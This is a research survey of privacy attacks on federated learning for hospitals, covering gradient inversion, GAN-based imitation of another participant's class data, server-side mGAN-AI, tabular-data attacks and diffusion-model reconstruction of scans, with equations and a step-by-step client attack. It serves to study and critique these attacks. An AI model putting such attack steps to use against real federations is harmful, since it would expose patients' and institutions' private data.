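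An attack could fail just because the attacker searched badly. To check this, the researchers started from random noise and moved in small steps towards the true image. At each step they tested whether moving towards the true image brought the gradients closer together than moving in a random direction. For the object-locating networks, some random step did better about 90% of the time. An attacker starting from noise would therefore have had no useful signal to follow, and a better search method using the same measure probably wouldn't help. For two other networks, the true direction looked best but the attack still failed, perhaps because many different images produce nearly the same gradient.

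These results don't settle the question for hospitals. Valadi and colleagues tested one image per setting, and most of the team work for Scaleout Systems, which develops federated learning software. They say their conclusions don't cover common medical-imaging set-ups, which often use small networks, low-resolution images and designs that normalise before each convolution. DenseNet121, often used for chest X-rays, has such a design.

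The disagreement matters in cases like one in Sweden, where two healthcare providers used federated learning to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. According to Valadi and colleagues, the Swedish privacy authority concluded in 2023 that the weights each provider shared might contain sensitive information that an attack could expose, and the project ended without an extension. The model used tables of data, so tests on photographs provide little evidence about whether the authority was too cautious.

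The objection about realism also applies mainly to honest-but-curious servers. A malicious server doesn't need small batches or known labels, and MedLeak recovered most of a batch of 500 scans. The server does need the hospital to run a model that it has altered. The layer that Parampottupadam and colleagues added made their model only 1.4% larger, but they expect a routine check of the model's size to catch it. With a malicious server, a hospital's risk depends less on its network and batch size than on whether anyone inspects the model before training starts.

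## How can a GAN imitate another hospital's private data?

Gradient inversion requires one hospital's update, which normally only the server receives. *Deep Models Under the GAN* (Hitaj, Ateniese and Perez-Cruz, 2017) described an attack that another hospital in the federation could carry out using only the shared model. For example, an attacker with no tuberculosis X-rays trains a generator until the shared model classifies its images as tuberculosis. The images can look convincing, but whether they resemble any real patient depends mostly on how many patients' records are in the class.

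### From a GAN to an attack

In an ordinary GAN, the two networks compete over one quantity. If $D(x)$ is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that an image $x$ is real, and $G(z)$ is the generator's image for the random numbers $z$, they are playing for

$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

The first term is an average over real images, and the second is an average over generated ones. The discriminator raises the total by assigning real images a high probability of being real and generated images a low one. The generator affects only the second term, which it lowers by producing images to which the discriminator assigns a high probability.

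The generator learns from the discriminator's gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to raise the image's score, and it never sees a real image. Hitaj and colleagues compare the generator to a police artist who draws a suspect from a witness's reactions without having seen the face.

An attacker therefore needs no real images if somebody else trains a suitable discriminator. In a federation, the victim does this by training the shared model. Let $p_a(x; w)$ be the probability that the model, with weights $w$, gives to class $a$ (tuberculosis) for the image $x$. The attacker takes the current weights, $w_t$, and trains the generator towards

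$$\max_G \; \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log p_a(G(z);\, w_t)]$$

*Key Protected Classification for Collaborative Learning* (2019) likewise describes training the generator to produce samples that maximise the target class's probability under the shared model. For example, if the model gives a generated image a 20% chance of showing tuberculosis, the natural logarithm of that probability is about −1.6. The attacker adjusts the generator to raise the probability, and at 90% the logarithm is about −0.1.

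This alone may not be enough. A network can assign a very high probability to a pattern that looks meaningless to a person, because its training never covered such patterns. Model inversion, an older attack, often runs into this problem because it searches directly for pixels that give a high probability. When Hitaj and colleagues tried it on a convolutional network trained on handwritten digits, it produced no clear digits, whereas a GAN did. However, the GAN had an advantage because it trained alongside the network, while model inversion used only the finished version.

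The shared model was also trained to tell tuberculosis from other conditions, not to tell real X-rays from fake ones as a discriminator does. The attacker gets around this by adding fake X-rays to the training data under a false label.

### The attack step by step

Suppose two hospitals train a model together. The victim has X-rays showing tuberculosis (class $a$) and normal X-rays (class $b$). The attacker has only normal X-rays, but it also declared a class $c$, perhaps called "other findings", when the hospitals agreed on the labels.

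1. The hospitals train as usual until the model is reasonably accurate.
2. The victim downloads the shared model, trains it on tuberculosis and normal X-rays, and uploads its update.
3. The attacker downloads the new shared model and makes a copy to use as the discriminator.
4. The attacker trains its generator to produce images that this copy classifies as tuberculosis.
5. The attacker labels some of these images "other findings" and adds them to its own X-rays.
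6. The attacker trains the model on the mixture, uploads its update, and goes back to step 2.

The false labels in step 5 train the shared model to misclassify images that look like tuberculosis. The victim's next round of training has to correct this for its real X-rays, which it can do only by relying on details the fakes lack. Those details then enter the shared model, and the generator can learn them in the following round.

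Between them, the two hospitals are training the shared model towards

$$\max_w \; \mathbb{E}_{x \in a}[\log p_a(x; w)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log p_c(G(z); w)]$$

If $a$ and $c$ were the only classes, $p_c$ would equal $1 - p_a$, and this would be the discriminator's side of the GAN objective, with $p_a$ in place of $D$. The attacker can't compute the first term because it has no real tuberculosis X-rays, so the victim unknowingly computes it.

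The attack works only while training continues, because it depends on the victim responding to the fakes. It doesn't need anyone's individual update, so Hitaj and colleagues argue that secure aggregation would not stop it.

### Tests on digits and faces

Hitaj and colleagues used Shokri and Shmatikov's earlier system for joint training, in which participants take turns uploading some or all of their changes to a server that doesn't average them first. The digits came from MNIST, a standard collection with 60,000 training images, and the faces came from a set of 400 photographs, ten each of 40 people.

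| Images | Participants | Attacker's own data | Share of parameters exchanged | Generated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 2 | Digits 5 to 9 | All; all downloaded but 10% uploaded; 10% both ways | Readable digits |
| Faces | 2 | Photographs of 20 people | Several upload rates | Good likenesses, some of them noisy |
| Faces | 41 | None | All | Good likeness of the targeted person |

In the last test, each of the 40 honest participants held photographs of one person, and the attacker trained only on its own fakes.

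When the attacker trained a generator but did not send back fakes with false labels, the digits were much less sharp. The generator began to produce good images once the shared model was about 80% accurate. Hitaj and colleagues judged all these results by eye.

Hitaj and colleagues then repeated the attack with differential privacy, using Shokri and Shmatikov's method of adding noise to each uploaded number. With a privacy budget (epsilon) of 100 or 10 per number, training took longer but the attack still produced good images. With a budget of 0.01, the attack failed, but so did the training, because the noise kept the model from improving. They conclude that the attack works whenever the model is learning.

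The successful tests are weak evidence about differential privacy because their privacy budgets give almost no formal protection. The budgets for each uploaded number add up. The digit network has roughly 100,000 weights, so uploading a tenth of the changes at a budget of 10 each makes the total epsilon about 100,000 for a single pass through the data, compared with 200 in Bertoli's already very weak setting. Hitaj and colleagues acknowledge that their values are very large and that newer methods can reach single digits, but they tested the older method. Their stronger argument is about what the guarantee covers, and it depends on what the generator has recovered.

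### A typical record or a real one?

A perfect generator would produce images with the same distribution as the victim's class $a$. How much these images reveal about an individual depends on how many people's data the class contains. If it holds X-rays from 500 tuberculosis patients, the generated images would show what tuberculosis looks like across those patients, and most would not closely match any one of them. If it holds ten photographs of one woman, every generated image would look like her.

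Melis and colleagues made this objection soon after the attack appeared. They ran a GAN attack on a model that classified photographs by gender, and it produced generic female faces that did not show whether a particular woman's photograph was in the training data. They found no evidence that the generator could distinguish a training image from any other image of the same class. In their view, Hitaj and colleagues' results resemble the training data because all handwritten 9s look alike and each class in the face test was one person.

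Hitaj and colleagues were fairly open about this, and in one example they consider medical records. If the victim's device holds ordinary records, the attacker will get generic records and may learn nothing of interest, but if it holds records of cancer patients, the attacker will see nonexistent patients who all have cancer. They say this may count as a privacy violation, depending on the context.

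The attacker in this example learns a group property, namely that the victim holds cancer patients' records, and perhaps what those records tend to contain, but not who the patients are. The attacker may already know the group property, because the attack assumes that all participants know one another's labels. If one of the labels is "lung cancer", the attacker knows before training that some participant has such patients. It would learn more if the labels were meaningless codes. Hitaj and colleagues give the example of a class of horse pictures labeled "jj3h221f". The attacker could tell from the generated images that the class shows animals, probably horses.

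Hitaj and colleagues displayed each generated digit beside the training image closest to it. The pairs look alike, but MNIST has about 6,000 training images of each digit, so any well-drawn 3 will have a near match among them. The match doesn't show that the generator learned from that particular image.

A better test would set aside half of the tuberculosis X-rays at random before training. For each generated image, the researchers would check whether the closest real X-ray was one the model had trained on or one they had set aside. If the generator had learned only what tuberculosis looks like, the closest X-ray would be from the training set about half the time. If that happened 90% of the time, the generator would have learned something about individual patients.

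Melis and colleagues also object that the attack needs one participant to hold all the data for a class, and they knew of no real federation where one did. In medicine, though, one specialist centre may treat every patient with a rare disease. Even then, if the centre has hundreds of patients, the generator learns only what they have in common. The danger to an individual is greatest when the class is also very small, or when the model is meant to recognise people, as with a watch that identifies its wearer by heartbeat.

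### The argument about differential privacy

Hitaj and colleagues stress that their attack does not break differential privacy. A guarantee for single records limits how well anyone can tell whether a particular photograph of a woman, $X$, was in the training data. The generator produces a different photograph, $X'$, that nobody can tell apart from $X$ by eye, so the attacker learns what the woman looks like even though the guarantee holds. Hitaj and colleagues conclude that a guarantee for single records is the wrong one for joint training.

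The definition of differential privacy shows why. It compares training with and without *one* record. If the victim removes one of ten photographs of the same woman, nine remain, and the model hardly changes. To find out what the guarantee offers her as a person, one has to remove all ten. In the simplest version, with $\delta = 0$, each removal can multiply the probability of a result by up to $e^{\varepsilon}$, so for $k$ records the limit becomes

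$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{k\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S]$$

With an epsilon of 1, a single photograph can make a result at most 2.7 times as likely, but ten photographs can make it up to 22,000 times as likely. For a hospital with 1,000 tuberculosis X-rays, the limit is e^1,000, which is too large to mean anything in practice. Differential privacy for single records can't hide what a whole class looks like, and a model that hid this would be useless for diagnosis.

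Supporters of differential privacy reply that it was never meant to hide such things. Bun, Desfontaines and colleagues (2021) made the general argument in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*, which concerned a dispute about the US census, not GANs. Medical studies have shown that smoking causes cancer, so anyone who knows that Mr. S smokes can infer that he has a higher risk. They argue that this does not violate his privacy, since the studies would have found the same thing without him, and that to call it a violation "is to define science to be a privacy attack".

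This reply works well for the cancer cohort, because the generator would have produced much the same imaginary patients if one patient had refused to take part. It doesn't work for the woman whose photographs make up a whole class, because the generator couldn't have drawn her face without her data. The two sides disagree less than it may seem, since Hitaj and colleagues accept that a guarantee covering everything a user or device contributes would protect against their attack, though they didn't know how to build a practical system with one.

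Privacy guarantees for individual patients don't cover information about the hospital as a whole. Even if every patient were well protected, a generator could still reveal how ill the hospital's patients usually are or which groups it mostly treats, which the hospital might not want a competitor to know.

### mGAN-AI, an attack by the server

If several hospitals have data from the same class, a client attacking the shared model can't choose which hospital's data to imitate, but the server can because it receives each hospital's update separately. *Beyond Inferring Class Representatives* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2018) uses these separate updates to train a GAN to imitate one hospital's data, in an attack called mGAN-AI (multi-task GAN for auxiliary identification).

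The discriminator has the same layers as the shared model up to the last one, where it has three outputs. They estimate whether an image is real, which category it belongs to, and whether it comes from the victim or from another client. In each round, the server does the following:

1. It sends out the shared model and collects the updates.
2. It adds the victim's update to the shared model and loads the resulting weights into the discriminator, which biases the discriminator towards the victim's data.
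3. For each client, it searches for artificial images that would have produced that client's update. This is gradient inversion, and the results can be rough.
4. It trains the discriminator to tell real images from generated ones and the victim's artificial images from the other clients'. The real images are auxiliary data, such as the test set that a server often keeps to check the model.
5. It trains the generator to produce images that score well on all three outputs.

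In simplified form, the generator tries to make

$$\log D_{\text{real}}(\hat{x}) + \log D_{\text{category}}(\hat{x}) + \log D_{\text{victim}}(\hat{x})$$

as large as possible for its images $\hat{x}$. The last term is the new part. Without it, the generator could satisfy the other two with a typical image from anybody's data.

This is the passive version, in which the server follows the protocol. In the active version, the server trains a separate copy of the model with only the victim, much as in Nasr and colleagues' isolation attack. That copy reflects only the victim's data, so the server no longer needs to tell clients apart.

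Wang and colleagues first tested the passive attack on digits with ten clients. Each client had 100 images from three of the ten digits, and the victim's digits were rotated. The generated digits had the same rotation. In a second test, also with ten clients, the victim had photographs of two people wearing glasses, while other clients had photographs of the same people without glasses. The generator produced images of these people with glasses, and its images of other people were badly distorted.

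The test with glasses shows that the attack can recover something specific to one client, since each person's appearance alone would not have led the generator to add glasses. For a hospital, the equivalent might be a mark left by its scanner or a feature common among its patients. But glasses and rotation are properties of a whole set of images. Wang and colleagues write that the attack can reconstruct actual training samples, yet they don't compare its output with photographs of the same people in glasses that were left out of the victim's training data. The generated faces could therefore be new images of the right people rather than copies of training photographs.

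The inception score, the paper's numerical measure, doesn't settle this either. It is higher when a standard classifier confidently assigns each generated image to a category and the images cover many categories. The lowest possible score is 1. The table shows the results for faces with 20 clients.

| Images | Inception score |
|---|---|
| Real photographs | 1.55 |
| mGAN-AI, passive | 1.42 |
| mGAN-AI, active | 1.61 |
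| Hitaj and colleagues' attack | 1.18 |
| Model inversion | 1.01 |

The active attack's images scored higher than the real photographs, which is possible because the score measures how clear and varied images are, not how closely they match the victim's.

### Does averaging stop the first attack?

In this comparison, Hitaj and colleagues' attack produced no recognisable faces, and Wang and colleagues attribute this to federated averaging. Under the older system, the attacker's changes went straight into the shared model. When the server averages the updates of 20 equally weighted clients, the attacker's update gets only a twentieth of the weight, so the attacker's false labels may barely affect the victim.

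Averaging doesn't always stop the attack, though. *Privacy Attack in Federated Learning is Not Easy* (Zhu, Huang and Xie, 2024) tested it on digits using federated averaging. With ten clients, the attacker's generator produced clearly recognisable 3s after three rounds. With 100 clients, the images were much worse but still readable as 3s. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the attack failed completely over 30 rounds, although the researchers had not tuned it for those images.

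The type of image therefore seems to matter at least as much as the averaging. The digit 3 is a simple shape that varies little from image to image. Medical scans are more varied than digits but more uniform than photographs of horses or lorries, so neither result applies to them directly.

Zhu, Huang and Xie also consider the attack unrealistic because it needs an extra output in the shared model for the fakes, and a client has no authority to change the model. Wang and colleagues make the same criticism. This criticism would not apply if the hospitals chose their labels together and the attacker proposed a plausible extra class then, as Hitaj and colleagues' threat model allows. An attacker can also avoid needing the extra class by giving the fakes an existing label.

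Researchers still use the client-side attack to test defences. In *LaDP-FL*, Li, Gui and colleagues (2026) assume a curious client that uses the shared model as its discriminator. Their defence raised the Fréchet inception distance (FID) of the generated images by more than 12.84% compared with other methods. FID measures how much a set of generated images differs overall from a set of real ones. A higher value means the generated images are less realistic, but like the inception score, it doesn't show whether any of them matched a real person.

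*Byzantine Outside, Curious Inside* (2025) describes an attack by a malicious client that doesn't use a GAN. The client manipulates its own updates, then uses gradient inversion to reconstruct other clients' data. Because this attack targets actual records, it is potentially more serious for patients than one that learns what a class looks like.

### Tables of records

Hospital records often come as tables, and nobody can tell by eye whether a row of numbers is realistic. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Federated Learning for Tabular Data*, adapted the client-side attack to tables and measured its success statistically. They used bank data, but the method would be the same for patient data.

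The attacker is a client that knows the model and its labels and has its own records with the same columns, but few or no records from the target class. It waits until the shared model is accurate on its own data, for example 85%, then trains a generator to produce fake records and labels them as an existing class. The fake records should make up no more than about 5% of its data, or the shared model has trouble converging. Wu and colleagues aimed to learn the distribution of each column in the target class, such as its range of incomes, not to recover anyone's row.

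They used two measures. For numerical columns, the Wasserstein distance is the average amount by which the generated values would have to move to match the real distribution. If every generated age were exactly five years too high, the distance would be 5. For columns with categories, they used the Jensen–Shannon measure,

$$\text{JSD}(p, q) = \sqrt{\frac{\text{KL}(p\,\|\,m) + \text{KL}(q\,\|\,m)}{2}}$$

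where $p$ and $q$ are the shares of each category in the generated and the real data, $m$ is their average, and $\text{KL}(p\,\|\,m) = \sum_i p_i \log_2 (p_i/m_i)$. It is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when the two sets have no categories in common.

In the first experiment, two clients trained a model to predict which of a bank's 5,000 customers had taken a personal loan. The attacker held half the records, but only 1% of its customers, or about 25 people, had taken loans. These borrowers had incomes of about 50 to 150 on the dataset's scale. After 1,000 rounds, the generated borrowers had incomes of about 100 to 200, close to the true range. The attacker's 25 borrowers must have been rather unrepresentative, because a random sample of that size would usually have given a fair idea of the range without any attack.

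In the second experiment, three clients held the records of 10,000 credit-card applicants, who were private-sector workers, commercial associates or state servants. The attacker had no records of state servants.

| State servants | Generated | Real |
|---|---|---|
| Secondary education | 64% | 58% |
| Higher education | 34% | 39% |
| Men | 46% | 23% |

The generated education figures are close to the real ones, with a Jensen–Shannon measure of about 0.05. The share of men is far off, with a measure of about 0.2. Wu and colleagues report a ratio of men to women of 0.84 in the generated data and 0.3 in the real data. The generator also learned that most state servants were married.

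According to Wu and colleagues, the misses occur because the generator learns only from the shared model, so it can't learn about a column that hardly affects the model's predictions. For columns that strongly affect them, the generator sometimes did better than GANs trained directly on the real records. A clinical model would presumably also leak most about the features that matter for the diagnosis.

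It's harder to say how much the attacker learned overall. State servants may resemble the other applicants in many ways, and most of the others may be married too. An attacker who assumed that state servants were like its own customers might have come close on several columns. How much the attack improved on that guess would be a better measure of the leak than how close its results came to the real data.

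Wu and colleagues say that the attack does not reveal any individual's data. The distribution of 1,400 state servants' ages identifies nobody. But if a table had only three patients in a class, the distribution of their ages would be nearly a list of those ages.

### Brain scans

In *Exposing Privacy Vulnerabilities in Federated Learning*, Islam, Neupane and colleagues (2025) tested a GAN attack on ND-5, a large collection of brain MRI scans. They designed the attack to work with any model and any way of combining updates, and they describe their assumptions about the attacker's knowledge as realistic. In the abstract, they report that the attack can "effectively reconstruct class-specific MRI images", but they give no similarity scores and do not claim a match with any patient.

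GAN attacks aim to produce representative samples of a target class, so even a completely successful attack would not recover a particular patient's scan. If the classes are types of tumour, a convincing image would show a brain with that type of tumour, as thousands of published scans already do. This would harm patients only if the generated scans were measurably closer to those in the training data than to other patients' scans from the same hospital. None of the GAN attacks described here, on digits, faces, bank records or brain scans, has passed that test.

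## How do generative models help an attacker who has little data?

A generative model can help an attacker when the hospital's update doesn't contain enough information to work out a patient's scan, or when the attacker has too few similar records to train a membership attack. It fills in the missing information or records using what it learned from other data. As a result, a reconstruction can show convincing anatomy that the patient doesn't have.

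### Searching for a code instead of pixels

Ordinary gradient inversion adjusts pixels and often fails because many different images have nearly the same gradient. Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Inversion with Generative Image Prior*, narrow the choice with a generator, which turns a short list of numbers, called a code, into a realistic image. The attacker trains the generator beforehand, then searches only for the code:

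$$\hat{z} = \arg\min_{z} \; d\big(\nabla \ell(G(z), y),\; g\big) \qquad\qquad \hat{x} = G(\hat{z})$$

Here $z$ is the code, $G(z)$ is the generator's image, $y$ is the label, $g$ is the client's gradient, and $d$ measures how far apart two gradients are. The reconstruction, $\hat{x}$, is the image that the best code produces. Researchers call a generator used this way a generative prior.

The readmission model shows why this helps. Its gradient for two patients had three numbers, too few to find four unknown values, an age and a creatinine level for each patient. If the attacker knew a rule that gave a patient's usual creatinine from their age, only the two ages would be unknown, and three numbers would normally be enough to find them. But if one patient had kidney disease and didn't fit the rule, the attacker would get a plausible record with the wrong values.

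A generator is a much more complicated rule of the same kind. DCGAN, an early image generator, uses a code of 100 numbers for a colour image 32 pixels across, which has 3,072 values. StyleGAN, a later one, uses 8,192 numbers for an image with 196,608 values.

The generator also restricts how the image can change during the search. Let $v$ be the gradient of the mismatch with respect to the pixels, and let $J$ be the matrix that records how fast each pixel changes with each number in the code. A small step of size $\eta$ on the code changes the image by about

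$$\Delta x \approx -\eta\, J J^{\top} v$$

Multiplying by $J^{\top}$ removes any part of $v$ that would turn the image into something the generator can't produce, such as random speckle. *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (Peng, Han and colleagues, 2025) identifies this filtering as one reason generators help with model inversion, and the same calculation applies here.

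### What the generator must have learned

The generator's training images need to resemble the private ones. When Jeon and colleagues tried to recover faces using a generator trained on CIFAR-10, a set of animal and vehicle photographs, the search over codes failed completely. Bouros and Liavas (2026), in *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints*, point out that an attacker may not have suitable images. They describe newer methods that work with a poorer match but still need a pretrained generator or a small collection of similar images.

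An attacker needs similar images to train a generator, but this requirement protects hospitals less than it might seem to. Large public collections of chest X-rays can be used to attack a chest X-ray model, though images of a rare disease would be harder to find. Jeon and colleagues found that their generator helped more with faces than with varied photographs, because faces are easier to learn. Medical images of one type may also be easier to learn, since they resemble one another more than ordinary photographs do.

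An attacker at another hospital in the federation may not need a generator. Usynin, Rueckert and Kaissis (2022), in *Beyond Gradients*, assume an attacker who captures a victim's gradient and also has images of the same class. Their attack favors reconstructions that activate the model's internal layers much as one of the attacker's own images does. This gave better reconstructions than matching gradients alone. They expect images with little variation, such as abdominal CT scans, to be especially vulnerable.

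### Larger batches and noisier gradients

No generator can produce every possible image, so Jeon and colleagues search in two stages. They first find the best code for each image, then adjust the generator's weights separately for each image to match the gradient more closely. They tested this on photographs 64 pixels across, in batches of four, using an untrained ResNet-18 and a generator trained on the same kind of photographs.

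| What the attack adjusted | PSNR | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 13.8 dB | 0.25 |
| Code only | 14.3 dB | 0.31 |
| Code, then generator weights | 15.6 dB | 0.39 |
| Pixels, using the batch's normalisation averages | 15.5 dB | 0.35 |
| Code, then generator weights, using those averages | 16.3 dB | 0.43 |

The generator alone reduced the typical pixel error from about 52 grey levels to 42, which is still large. It improved the result about as much as knowing the batch's normalisation averages, which a client may not share.

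The generator still helped with larger batches. With it, the PSNR for a batch of 32 was about the same as the pixel search achieved for a batch of four. The normalisation averages were little help at 32 images because they are taken over the whole batch and so constrain each image less as the batch grows, whereas the generator constrains every image separately.

When Jeon and colleagues added random noise to the gradient at a level of 0.01, the generator still did better than a pixel search that used a gradient without noise. At a level of 0.1, most of its advantage disappeared. A generator can therefore make up for some missing information, but not if the gradient is too noisy.

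### Learning a generator from the updates

Jeon and colleagues also showed that an attacker without suitable images may be able to train the generator on the clients' gradients. The attacker starts with an untrained generator and a sample of gradients, and finds the codes whose images best match each gradient. The attacker then adjusts the generator's weights to improve the matches across the whole sample, and repeats this with new samples.

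In one test, 200 clients each sent four gradients computed from face photographs shrunk to 32 pixels across. The generator gradually learned to produce faces, and its reconstructions were better than those from a generator trained on the wrong kind of image. A server could in principle use the same method to learn what a federation's scans look like, but this test used very small images.

*CGIR* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) fits a new generator to each update, without any outside images. The server first infers the labels from the last layer's gradient, allowing for repeated labels. It then adjusts the weights of an untrained generator until its images match both the gradient and the labels, which recovers the general layout. Finally, it adjusts the pixels directly to fill in detail.

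An untrained generator can help because its design favours images with coherent shapes over random speckle. On batches of eight images, with ResNet-18, CGIR, which uses such a generator, had an average PSNR of 44 decibels on CIFAR-10, compared with 33 for Geiping and colleagues' pixel search. On larger photographs of faces, the figures were 15.5 and 11.3. On varied photographs 128 pixels across, the two methods were almost equal, at 12.9 and 12.8.

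CGIR can't add anatomy learned from public scans because it wasn't trained on any. Its mistakes are therefore less likely to look like a real patient, but the attack also has less other information to use when the gradient contains little.

### GradInvDiff and medical scans

Newer attacks often replace the GAN with a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into an image by removing the noise in many small steps. *GradInvDiff* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, MICCAI 2025) uses diffusion models trained on public medical images. The attacker is an honest-but-curious server that infers the labels from a client's update.

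At each step, the diffusion model predicts a slightly cleaner image, $\mu_\theta$. The attack adjusts this prediction five times to bring its gradient closer to the hospital's, keeps the best version, $\mu^*$, and blends the two:

$$\mu = \gamma_t\, \mu^* + (1 - \gamma_t)\, \mu_\theta$$

The weight $\gamma_t$ falls steadily from 1 at the first step to 0 at the last. The hospital's gradient therefore has the most influence over the general outline, and the diffusion model over the finest details. Diffusion models also add a little random noise at each step, and GradInvDiff keeps only the part of it that lies along the direction of the gradient-based adjustment.

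The researchers tested the attacks on chest X-rays that were 224 pixels across, and on liver CT slices and microscope images of blood cells that were 64 pixels across. They compared GradInvDiff with four other attacks: Deep Leakage from Gradients, a variant of Deep Leakage that infers the label first, Geiping and colleagues' pixel search, and GGDM, an earlier attack that uses a diffusion model. The table gives results for single images on ResNet-18. It omits Deep Leakage and its variant, which mostly did worse. LPIPS compares two images using the internal values of a neural network, and a *lower* value means they look more alike.

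| Images | Measure | Pixel search | GGDM | GradInvDiff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | PSNR | 15.7 dB | 16.8 dB | 16.4 dB |
| | SSIM | 0.26 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| | LPIPS | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Liver CT | PSNR | 14.2 dB | 15.1 dB | 20.7 dB |
| | SSIM | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.71 |
| | LPIPS | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Blood cells | PSNR | 11.5 dB | 14.4 dB | 17.8 dB |
| | SSIM | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| | LPIPS | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.19 |

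GradInvDiff was clearly the best on liver scans, where all three scores improved. On chest X-rays, its LPIPS was less than half of GGDM's, but its PSNR and SSIM were slightly worse. With LeNet, a smaller network, GradInvDiff's SSIM on chest X-rays was 0.72, below even the pixel search's 0.78. Wang, Gan and colleagues attribute this to a known trade-off between making an image look realistic and matching the original pixel by pixel. But a more realistic X-ray matters for a patient's privacy only if the added detail is accurate.

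They tested larger batches only on blood cells, without running the other attacks for comparison. On ResNet-18, PSNR fell from 17.8 decibels for one image to 15.0 for four and 12.9 for eight, and SSIM fell from 0.58 to 0.39. The typical pixel error was about 1.8 times as large for eight images as for one, although the researchers call the quality stable. Adding noise with a level of 0.01 to the gradient of a single image lowered PSNR by less than one decibel.

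They also don't explain how they kept the target images out of the diffusion models' training data. If that data included any of the targets or other scans of the same patients, the attack would have had an unfair advantage.

### When the generator invents anatomy

A diffusion model or GAN always produces some plausible image, whether or not the update contains enough information to support it. Suppose 5% of the public X-rays used for training show a lung nodule, and the generator has learned this rate correctly. Bayes' rule gives the odds that the patient has a nodule after seeing the gradient, $g$:

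$$\frac{P(\text{nodule} \mid g)}{P(\text{no nodule} \mid g)} = \frac{0.05}{0.95} \times \frac{P(g \mid \text{nodule})}{P(g \mid \text{no nodule})}$$

If the gradient is equally likely with or without a nodule, the last fraction is 1 and the probability stays at 5%. An attack that draws images at random from the remaining possibilities will put a nodule in about one reconstruction in 20, whether or not the patient has one. An attack that looks for the most probable image will usually leave the nodule out. Even if the gradient is three times as likely with a nodule as without one, the probability rises only to 14%.

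PSNR would barely reflect a missing nodule. A 224-by-224-pixel X-ray has 50,176 pixels, and a round nodule 10 pixels wide covers about 79 of them. If the nodule is 40 grey levels brighter than the surrounding lung, a reconstruction that is perfect except for the missing nodule has a PSNR of 44 decibels. A reconstruction that shows the nodule correctly but is 20 grey levels too bright everywhere scores only 22. *Privacy-Preserving Autoencoder for Collaborative Object Detection* (2024) gives a real example of this problem, in which a face and a licence plate are visible in a photograph at 28.0 decibels but hidden in another at 41.4 decibels.

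*Privacy Assessment on Reconstructed Images* (2023) compared PSNR, SSIM and similar scores with several people's judgements of whether they could recognise each reconstruction, using four attacks and five image collections. The scores were only weakly related to people's judgements and often contradicted one another. But asking people whether a reconstructed X-ray is recognisable wouldn't reveal invented anatomy, because a generator's X-ray is recognisable as a chest even if it shows the wrong patient's.

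GAN-based attacks can also misplace anatomical structures. Wang, Gan and colleagues say this happens often, and Xu and colleagues raise a similar concern about images that change orientation or lose important content. However, GradInvDiff's tests include no GAN-based attack, so they don't show that a diffusion model solves the problem.

*Breaking the Privacy Promise* (Badiya, Manna and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence from vision transformers whose clients train only a small set of added weights. Even a GAN could not reliably place the image patches, because some reconstructions with patches in the wrong order produced nearly the correct gradient. The researchers then had the server add trainable values for each patch's position, so that the update contained more information about the layout. On CIFAR-10, this raised the PSNR of Jeon and colleagues' attack by about 10 decibels.

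### Checking whether the detail is real

Researchers can check a reconstruction by comparing it with the patient's real scan and with the nearest image in the generator's public training data. If it is closer to the training image, the generator may have mostly reproduced somebody else's anatomy. They could also repeat the attack with another patient's gradient. If the result matches the first patient's scan just as well, the apparent success came from features that chests have in common.

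*Visual Privacy Auditing with Diffusion Models* (Schwethelm, Kaiser and colleagues, 2024) makes a related comparison. It assumes a malicious server that alters the model so that the gradient is a copy of the image. The client adds random noise to the gradient for differential privacy, and the server uses a diffusion model to remove it. To judge the results, the researchers measured how similar unrelated images in the same collection were to one another.

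With heavy noise, the reconstructions looked realistic but were no more like the originals than unrelated images were. With less noise, they often had the right general features, such as a person's gender, but the wrong details. The researchers also tried to reconstruct chest X-rays with a diffusion model trained on ordinary photographs. The mismatch made the attack less successful, but it still gave reasonable results when the noise was light.

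A real attacker has no original to compare with, so Schwethelm and colleagues suggest generating several images from the same noisy gradient and trusting the features that recur. On photographs, the similarity among five such images was a good estimate of their similarity to the original. This should work if the diffusion model has learned the right range of possible images, because the original is then like one more sample from that range. The method could mislead an attacker whose model learned from different patients. If every public X-ray in the training data shows the heart on the left, every reconstruction may too, even for a rare patient whose heart is on the right.

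Another test is whether a reconstruction can identify the patient. Researchers could train a network to recognise when two X-rays belong to the same person, then use it to match each reconstruction to a different X-ray of the same patient among those of, say, 1,000 people. Guessing would be right 0.1% of the time. Usynin and colleagues did something similar with photographs of faces. Their reconstructions were closer to the originals, as measured by face-recognition software, than those from gradients alone. They also inferred attributes such as age and gender, even from some incomplete reconstructions. Ziegler and colleagues' tests of sex and age in X-rays were a weaker test of identity, because many patients share the same sex and age.

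Radiologists could test whether the reconstructions preserve signs of disease by reading them without seeing the originals. They would need to count invented lesions as well as preserved ones. Suppose 20 of 100 patients have nodules. If nodules appear in the reconstructions for 12 of those 20, but also for 40 of the 80 patients without nodules, the reconstructions reveal very little about who has them.

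Wang, Gan and colleagues write that GradInvDiff recovers diagnostically critical details, but they report only PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS. Their liver scans come from a collection made for tumour-detection research, so it should be feasible to test whether the tumours are visible in the reconstructions. Until someone does, the liver results are good evidence that the attack recovers more of a small CT slice than earlier methods did, but not that it reveals a diagnosis.

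### Making records for a membership attack

The second shortage affects an attacker who has the target's record but lacks similar records for training reference models. *GAN Enhanced Membership Inference* (2020) proposes that a client generate the missing records with a GAN. According to Bai and colleagues, the client uses the shared model as the discriminator and updates it as training proceeds. The client then uses the generated records in place of real ones in Shokri and colleagues' attack.

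*GAN Enhanced Membership Inference* reports an accuracy of 98%. Determining how much the GAN contributed would require comparing this figure with the accuracy of the same attack using only the client's own records, and of one using real records from the other clients. The accuracy also depends on what the non-members were like.

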